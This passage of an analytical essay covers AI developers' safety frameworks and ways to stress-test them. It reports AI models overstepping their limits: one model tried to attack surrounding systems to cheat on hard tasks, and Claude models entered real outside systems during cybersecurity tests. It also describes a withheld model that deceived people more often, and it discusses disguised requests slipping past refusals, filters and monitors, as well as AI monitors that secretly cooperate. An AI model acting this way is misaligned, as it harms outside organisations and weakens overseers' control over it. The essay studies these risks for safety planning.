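After the break-in, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and strengthened those walls. It also built new tests in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, never tried. This is encouraging evidence about one form of misbehaviour, but OpenAI designed the tests around an accident that had already happened.

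Anthropic disclosed the other four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In all four, Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

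Anthropic's policy did not list this event. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its threshold for misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe permanently more likely. The intrusions were far less serious than that, and a policy on catastrophes need not include every accident. Still, the incidents revealed a weak assumption that could matter in a more serious case. The testers had told the models that nothing was real, which gave the models a reason to ignore their usual caution and left only the network barrier as a safeguard.

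eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Meta, too, disclosed a case of a model reaching real organisations during an evaluation. None of these accidents was an exceedance, because the damage remained far below the level at which the companies call a harm catastrophic. They are better evidence that several developers had trusted the isolation of their tests too much.

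### Models that outrun the schedule

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, and by September it had one at Critical. Bank supervisors can usually assume that this year's banks resemble last year's, but an AI developer that assumed the same about its models would have underestimated their capabilities by two levels within seventeen months.

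In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he had predicted a score of 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

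A developer that relied on the consensus of outside experts to predict what its next model could do would therefore have prepared for too weak a model. However, Todd scored forecasts of measures such as test results and company revenue, which may rise faster than the ability to cause a disaster. Not every group underestimated progress, as the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The record also covers only eighteen months, and one unusually rapid period can make cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

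Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report may therefore be seven months old when the next one appears. A dangerous ability that doubled every four months would more than triple in that time. Anthropic reduces this delay by publishing an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

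More frequent testing lowers the quality of the work. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but lengthened the interval to six in 2024 because teams were rushing. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the Critical level, and left the safeguards for that level to be specified later. The company then had to specify them while Astra was already in development. Less than four weeks passed between the first announcement that Astra might be at the Critical level and the release described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI did hold back parts of the work during those weeks, but it had little time to write a safety standard and then prove that a model met it.

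Companies also revise the thresholds as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In July it clarified the definition, under which one way to cross the threshold is for AI's own contribution to double the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, progress worth a ninefold increase in computing power each year would have to become worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

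Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to threefold a year, and that AI raised it back to ninefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the speed of progress, but the observed rate has not changed. Under the July wording, this does not count. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect one. This definition of the danger is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research, which creates opportunities for sabotage, before it crossed the threshold. The separate threshold for sabotage would then have to cover that risk.

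Legal definitions change even more slowly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no good way to stay current. The law's drafters recognised that it might become outdated, but their remedy was an annual report by a state agency. This is better than having no required review, as with the rainfall curves and levee heights, but the legislature must still amend the law to change a definition.

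### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the most sweeping criticism. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, but the views are their own. They compare a developer to someone walking through a minefield, who must avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting them and allow for those she cannot detect. They think the frameworks make a fair attempt at the first task, do less about the second and do almost nothing about the third.

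Their best example is an inconsistency in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company wrote that it did not yet understand the danger of highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. But it also promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left out posed a substantial risk, which it could hardly do for a danger it did not understand. DHSC faced a similar difficulty with unknown pathogens and chose a figure of 200 deaths.

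Collman and colleagues also object that none of the companies put a probability on disaster. They want each developer to estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the benefits. They suspect companies avoid making this estimate because an honest figure would frighten investors and lawmakers.

The reviewed versions of the frameworks date from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since answered some of the criticism. OpenAI now acknowledges that tests give only a lower bound, and reports that it estimates both the probability and the severity of several risks. Anthropic has to assess the overall risk in each report and explain why the benefits justify it. But neither company has published a rule for deciding when an estimated probability is high enough to stop.

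The demand for a number is the weaker part of the case. Stiglitz and colleagues supplied one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and their "one in 500,000" probably did more harm than openly admitting ignorance would have. Seismologists benefited from numbers because they could compare them with decades of recorded shaking, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Collman and colleagues also present nuclear power as an industry that respects the limits of its knowledge, although its regulators spent years treating a breached containment as not credible. Their argument about unknown dangers is much stronger. OpenAI had described the danger behind the July break-in in general terms but had not prepared for the form it took, and a developer is likely to be even less prepared for a danger it has not described at all.

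Anthropic defends its approach mainly by pointing to competition. Until February 2026, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It then separated what it would do on its own from what it believes the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to the industry measures unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research.

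GovAI considered it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that Anthropic would not follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

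Both sides could be right. A promise that a company will drop under pressure gives little assurance, but people may have relied on it. Whether a lone pause would make the world safer depends on how much influence the careful company would lose and how dangerous its own model is, and nobody has measured either. But every competitor can make the same argument against pausing alone. Each then resembles the planner who pays the full cost of protection but bears only part of the loss, and therefore buys too little. Anthropic has responded by promising that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained.

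In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety frameworks are only fantasy documents, because OpenAI's tests led it to give up a product in a very competitive market, while BP's spill plan did not stop that company from drilling a well. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes safeguards for every stage, beginning with the containment of models during research.

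But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. The same is largely true of Anthropic, where the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if its independent trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. British departments also score their own risks, but others then review the result.

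## Ways to test frontier AI against worse cases

Researchers have proposed several ways to find worse cases than an AI developer would choose on its own. They borrowed most of these methods from insurance, nuclear power and banking, and have so far only partly tried them on AI.

### Writing a catastrophe, then pricing it

Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of past fires. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, or a full list of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the problem between two teams. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes. The other, made up of underwriters (people who assess risks for insurers), estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

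They sort events into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and a real disaster moves it to the observed group. The model assumes that nobody forgets anything, so events never move back. The British government's failure to find its own SARS plan suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

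The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Z*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and *Z*ᵢ is the cost of each. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and their costs are independent draws from one distribution. An analyst with *T* years of records containing *N* events estimates the rate as λ = *N*/*T* and the average cost as ξ, the sum of the costs divided by *N*. The expected loss per year is λξ.

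An analyst who uses only observed losses stops there. Carpenter and colleagues add the underwriters' figures for every imagined scenario:

expected yearly loss = λξ for observed events + the sum of λξ for imagined events.

Suppose AI has caused two serious incidents in ten years, one costing £1 billion and the other £3 billion. The rate is 0.2 incidents a year and the average cost is £2 billion, so the expected loss is £0.4 billion a year. The first team then writes three scenarios, and the underwriters price them.

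| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the payment system | 1 in 50 | £10 billion | £0.2 billion |
| Long failure of the power grid | 1 in 200 | £100 billion | £0.5 billion |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 2,000 | £1,000 billion | £0.5 billion |

The three scenarios add £1.2 billion, bringing the total to £1.6 billion, four times the figure from observed losses. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might still hear about some of these dangers. If she allows for a quarter of that £1.2 billion, her estimate is £0.7 billion, which is £0.9 billion below the underwriters' estimate.

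The spread of possible losses grows much more than the average. If the scenarios are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly loss rises from £1 billion to about £23.5 billion, almost entirely because of the epidemic. In about 38 years out of 39, none of the three scenarios would happen, so anyone who prepared for them would usually seem to have wasted money.

The total expected loss also depends heavily on the probability of an epidemic, which is the number the underwriters know least about. Raising their estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 increases the expected loss from £1.6 billion to £6.1 billion, while lowering it to 1 in 20,000 reduces the expected loss to £1.15 billion.

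Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the risk. But they measure her error against the underwriters' estimates, which they assume are right on average, so the result follows largely from that assumption. They also model catastrophes as independent, although they acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters after somebody discovers a new technique, and that a power failure would damage the financial system too. Such links don't change the sum of the expected losses, provided nobody counts the same damage twice, but they increase the losses in the worst years.

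### The invented bomb in Atlanta

The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023 at a named street corner in Atlanta. The blast scatters radioactive caesium, which a light south-westerly wind carries about 10 kilometres across the city. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the claims for workers' medical treatment.

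Because the scenario specifies a place, a time and a wind direction, an insurer can check which buildings it covers in the area and how many people work there. A vaguer question about "a radiological attack on a city" would let each insurer imagine a mild attack, and their answers would be hard to compare.

But the Treasury asked mainly for losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, so the precedent supports only the easier half of their proposal. Detail makes a loss easier to estimate but a probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb on that corner on that Tuesday is practically zero, while the chance of some radiological attack on some American city is much higher. Stiglitz and colleagues' figure of one in 500,000 for Fannie Mae's stress scenario was misleading for the same reason. Underwriters would have to price the whole class of events that a story represents,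 which somebody would have to define.

Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it. They want every such story to include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In this one, a suspicious request to the model could prompt security agencies to check laboratories. Such a story could therefore suggest a safeguard even if nobody believed its estimated probability.

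The two teams should stay independent because they need different habits of mind. A good storyteller makes an unlikely event feel real, which is useful for finding dangers but bad for judging their probability. Separate underwriters can read a terrifying story and still give it a tiny chance. Separation also helps the storytellers, who might avoid dangers whose probability is hard to estimate if they had to make the estimates themselves.

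Separating the two teams fails if both share the same fear. Carpenter and colleagues show that an inflated estimate is most likely to trigger a needless ban in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to balance it. They also acknowledge that terrorists could learn from the stories, which the organisers publish with their prices, and that a misaligned AI might prefer actions nobody had yet written about. Some stories would therefore have to stay private, which would make them harder for outsiders to criticise.

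They report no trial of the full procedure on AI and suggest that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

In 1967 Farmer proposed analysing a whole range of reactor accidents, with a probability for each. His idea became *probabilistic risk assessment*, which American regulators first applied on a large scale in 1975. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook that a developer or outside evaluator can use to assess a single AI system.

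The assessors start with a description of the system and its safeguards, along with test results, evidence from similar systems and expert opinion. They then work through a long list of features that covers the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access that allow it to act, and the parts of society it might harm. They imagine each feature in turn at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. This makes it harder to test only the familiar dangers.

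They also look for harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and from incompetence, where it does something necessary badly. The two can combine. In 2026, Claude models had enough hacking skill to enter real companies' systems, but judged their surroundings so poorly that they treated the intrusions as if they didn't matter.

Next the assessors trace each path from the feature to the harm, working both forwards and backwards, and estimate the chance of each step. In a simple case,

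*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse | it exists) × *P*(harm | misuse).

Multiplying chances of 50%, 10% and 2% gives a result of 0.1%. The vertical bars matter because the steps affect one another. Suppose the 2% comes from past attacks by people without AI. If a model that helps plan an attack also helps hide it, the true figure might be 20%, which would raise the result tenfold to 1%. The workbook has a grid for recording how features interact and a list of ways harm spreads, such as many organisations relying on the same faulty model.

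Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact probabilities because there is so little data. Assessors instead place each scenario in one of nine broad bands of likelihood and one of six bands of severity. The lowest likelihood band is for events rarer than one in a trillion, and the severity bands range from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The workbook then produces a report card, a log of the reasoning, and a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity.

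The report card gives the highest risk level found in each group of features, not the average. This keeps twenty harmless scenarios from hiding a dangerous one, but it doesn't show how risks add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%, yet the report card would look the same as if there were only one scenario, and a reader would have to check the grid to notice the difference.

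The method can also overstate risk. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the workbook uses the highest estimate, so larger teams will tend to score the same system higher. The method also describes the tail only roughly, because a severity band shows that an outcome could be globally catastrophic but not how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows.

Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the method and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook as an early version undergoing its first user tests.

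### Risk models and safety cases

Anthropic asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a *safety case*. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A *risk model* instead starts with a danger and sets out the ways it could lead to harm, with the probability and severity of each.

A hospital might argue in a safety case that its wards will have power in an emergency because the backup generator has started in every monthly test. Somebody modelling the risk would instead ask what could leave the wards dark, and might discover that the generator's fuel pump runs on mains electricity. The evidence in the safety case was true, but nobody had looked for ways the backup power could fail.

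Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that a persuasive safety case can hide such gaps. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that safety cases encourage their writers to look for confirming evidence and would work better as attempts to show that a system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues would keep safety cases, but want developers to build a risk model first and use its results as part of the evidence.

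They also recommend better ways of handling dependence. One is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which events change the probability of others. Suppose that one attacker in five is skilled. A skilled attacker gets past a safeguard 30% of the time and escapes detection 50% of the time. For an unskilled attacker, the figures are 2% and 10%. Averaged over all attackers, the safeguard fails 7.6% of the time and detection fails 18% of the time. Multiplying these averages suggests that both fail in about 1.4% of attacks. The correct calculation keeps the two kinds of attacker apart:

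0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0316, or about 3.2%.

The simple method gives less than half the true risk because it overlooks that the same people defeat both defences.

Analysts can examine the tail by running such a model thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range, and reporting both the overall average loss and the average in the worst 1% of runs. The results depend on the ranges they choose. Touzet and colleagues note that models of cyber risk often assume thin tails and independent events for convenience, and so understate extreme losses. They favour showing several curves instead of one, so that a minister or manager can see how far the experts disagree.

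They also want guarantees against the gravest harms. In aviation, a manufacturer must show that an airliner can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Developers can't yet offer anything similar for AI. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to list every possible accident, it may find ways around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that engineers can prove is safe. This may be the right long-term aim, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model next month.

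Researchers have tried parts of this approach. In one exercise that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest tasks a model could solve, then estimated how often attackers with that model would succeed at one step of an attack. The exercise connects a test score to a real harm, which developers' own evaluations seldom do. Other researchers have estimated the damage from AI-assisted bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers several cyberattack scenarios. It starts with the risk without AI, estimates how AI changes each factor, links the factors in a Bayesian network, and compares estimates from people with estimates from language models. These studies deal with misuse, for which past crimes provide at least some data, and the chance of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate.

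### Starting from the catastrophe

A developer could also run a reverse stress test on its safety framework, as banks do with their capital. The developer would name a catastrophe, list everything that must go wrong for it to happen, and look for failures with a common cause.

Suppose criminals use a public AI model to disable a country's hospital computers for a month. The table lists what must go wrong if the model is capable of this.

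| What must go wrong | What might cause it |
|---|---|
| The model does not refuse | The criminals pose as security testers |
| The filter lets the request through | The same disguise |
| The monitor raises no alarm | The same disguise |
| The account check fails | A stolen identity |
| The hospitals cannot restore their systems | Backups kept on the same network |

If the first four safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all four will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if 2% of attempts use a disguise good enough to fool the model, the filter and the monitor together, criminals need only that disguise and a stolen identity. The chance that all four safeguards fail is then at least 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500.

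In engineering, a *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the disaster. Touzet and colleagues recommend finding these first, because they are the most direct routes to failure. In the example, adding another filter of the same kind would achieve little, while checking accounts more carefully or helping hospitals keep separate backups would achieve more. Developers can reach this conclusion without agreeing on how likely such an attack is.

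*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. The author assumes that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly and considers five kinds of cause: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. The author thinks the hot mess is the most likely if things do go badly.

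In one version, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Companies save their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the American government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

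None of this would necessarily breach a threshold in a developer's safety framework. The terrorist attack in the story is serious but not catastrophic, and the greatest damage comes from governments' reactions, which are second-round effects of the kind that the bank stress tests of the 2000s also left out. The essay also gives a reason to test every safeguard against more than one catastrophe. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users makes misuse less likely but gives those users more power over everyone else.

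The author's argument about monitoring suggests another possible common cause of failure, which is secret cooperation between AI models. Developers increasingly use AI models to watch other AI models, and if those models secretly cooperate, adding more monitors does not help. The author believes that extra monitors still help because current models fail in ways related to the task they were given and do not pursue hidden goals together, but accepts that this could change as models improve. Testers running a reverse stress test would therefore assume that secret cooperation had disabled every AI monitor at once, and ask which safeguards would remain.

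The essay illustrates the reasoning but does not test the method. It contains no probabilities, and the hot mess is too varied to fit neatly into a table. A closer precedent is a 2017 study by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, which diagrams the combinations of events that could lead to a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. That study does not estimate probabilities either, and it covers a future technology rather than one company's safeguards.

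### Allowing for growth between tests

A safeguard that is adequate when tested may be too weak by the next test. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety frameworks for comparing a model's present abilities with fixed milestones without systematically allowing for a sudden jump. They partly correct this in their own method by considering what would happen if each feature reached its highest plausible level.

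A developer could also calculate a margin. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, the company tests every *m* months, and it needs *s* months to build stronger safeguards. To have them ready in time, it must begin when the ability is still below the danger level by a factor of

2^((*m* + *s*)/*d*).

If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, tests run every six months, and safeguards take three months to build, the ability could grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in the nine months from one test until safeguards prompted by the next are ready. A company that waited until the model was halfway to the danger level before starting on safeguards could be too late.

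The calculation works only for a quantity that can sensibly double, such as the number of working attacks a model produces in a day. It is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If the quantity doubles every two months instead of four, the factor rises from 4.8 to almost 23. This lends some support to Anthropic's decision to drop its sixfold buffer.

Shortening the delays is easier than predicting the growth. With monthly tests and safeguards already built, the factor is only 1.2 at the slower growth rate and 1.4 at the faster one. Building the safeguards early costs money, and some may prove unnecessary, but the company no longer has to know exactly how fast its models will improve. Frequent tests can also force teams to rush, as Anthropic found, so the company might have to run a quick check each month and use it to decide when a full assessment is needed.

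### Who should set the test

In bank stress tests after 2008, central banks set the scenarios for the largest banks, instead of leaving this to the banks themselves, and changed them from one test to the next. For years the Federal Reserve also kept much of its own models secret so that banks could not arrange their loans to suit them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been able to do this because OFHEO, their regulator, published its equations.

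Secrecy may matter even more for AI, because test questions can end up in a model's training data. But a secret test is harder to correct. Banks have long complained that they cannot challenge mistakes in regulators' models that they are not allowed to see. A regulator could publish its methods and old questions, keep its current questions private, and let a few independent experts check them.

An outside evaluator isn't independent enough if the company it tests is also its customer. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies to rate them, and used the agencies' advice and published methods to design securities that would get high ratings. An AI evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income could come under similar pressure to set easy tests. Public bodies can also miss serious weaknesses. In 2010 and 2011, European supervisors' tests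 passed several banks shortly before they needed rescuing.

Central banks had independence from politicians, legal power over the companies they supervised and large staffs of specialists, which no AI regulator yet has to the same degree. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance. The developer would contribute its knowledge of the system without choosing how much risk is acceptable. But auditors might accept scenarios that are too mild, so the regulator should add a few of its own.

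### An unlimited worst case

For almost any powerful technology, somebody can invent a story in which everyone dies. If the damage in a scenario has no limit, any measure that might prevent it seems justified, however expensive or unlikely to work. Carpenter and colleagues warn of this danger and say that a horrific story should not by itself lead to the strictest regulation.

Planners can still compare two measures against the same catastrophe without putting a value on the damage. Suppose one costs £10 million and reduces the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, while another costs £5 million and reduces it by 1 in 100,000. The first reduces the risk five times as much per pound, whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or a billion. But the comparison doesn't show when to stop spending or whether to release the model. Somebody has to judge how much risk is tolerable to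 make those decisions.

### No track record

Nobody can check an underwriter's estimate of the damage from a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in these estimates, but assume that the errors cancel out on average. The errors won't cancel out if all the underwriters read the same alarming or reassuring articles.

Researchers can test some parts of a scenario. They can measure how often a disguised request gets past a filter, or compare experts' predictions about one step of a cyberattack with later attacks. They can also record how many real incidents somebody had described beforehand. This evidence would improve the models but would not validate the final probability.

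A method biologists use to count the fish in a lake might help estimate how many dangers remain unimagined. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team independently writes 20 scenarios and another writes 15, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 different scenarios between them, so about 30 are missing. The estimate will be too low if some dangers are hard for both teams to imagine, which is likely when they have similar backgrounds. Even so, a small overlap would be a sign that the combined list is far from complete.

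### Resilience instead of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer general resilience to policies based on speculative probabilities. Resilience means the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital with separate backups can recover from a criminal's attack, an AI agent's mistake or a burst pipe without its managers having to know which will come first.

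*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* also calls for more resilience, though alongside controls on the models. Freely available models keep improving, so refusing to answer dangerous questions about biology will only buy time. Governments could use that time to detect new viruses earlier, develop vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural pandemics, so they could be worth paying for even if nobody attempted an attack with AI.

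This is a good argument against basing policy on a single figure for expected loss, which in the three-scenario example varied fivefold depending on one guess. It is weaker against the scenarios themselves, because people who want resilience still have to decide what to build. Britain's supposedly flexible influenza plan did not provide the mass testing that Covid-19 required. Writing down a few different catastrophes and checking the plan against each would have been an easy way to find the gap. Resilience also depends on having something left to recover with, so it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control.
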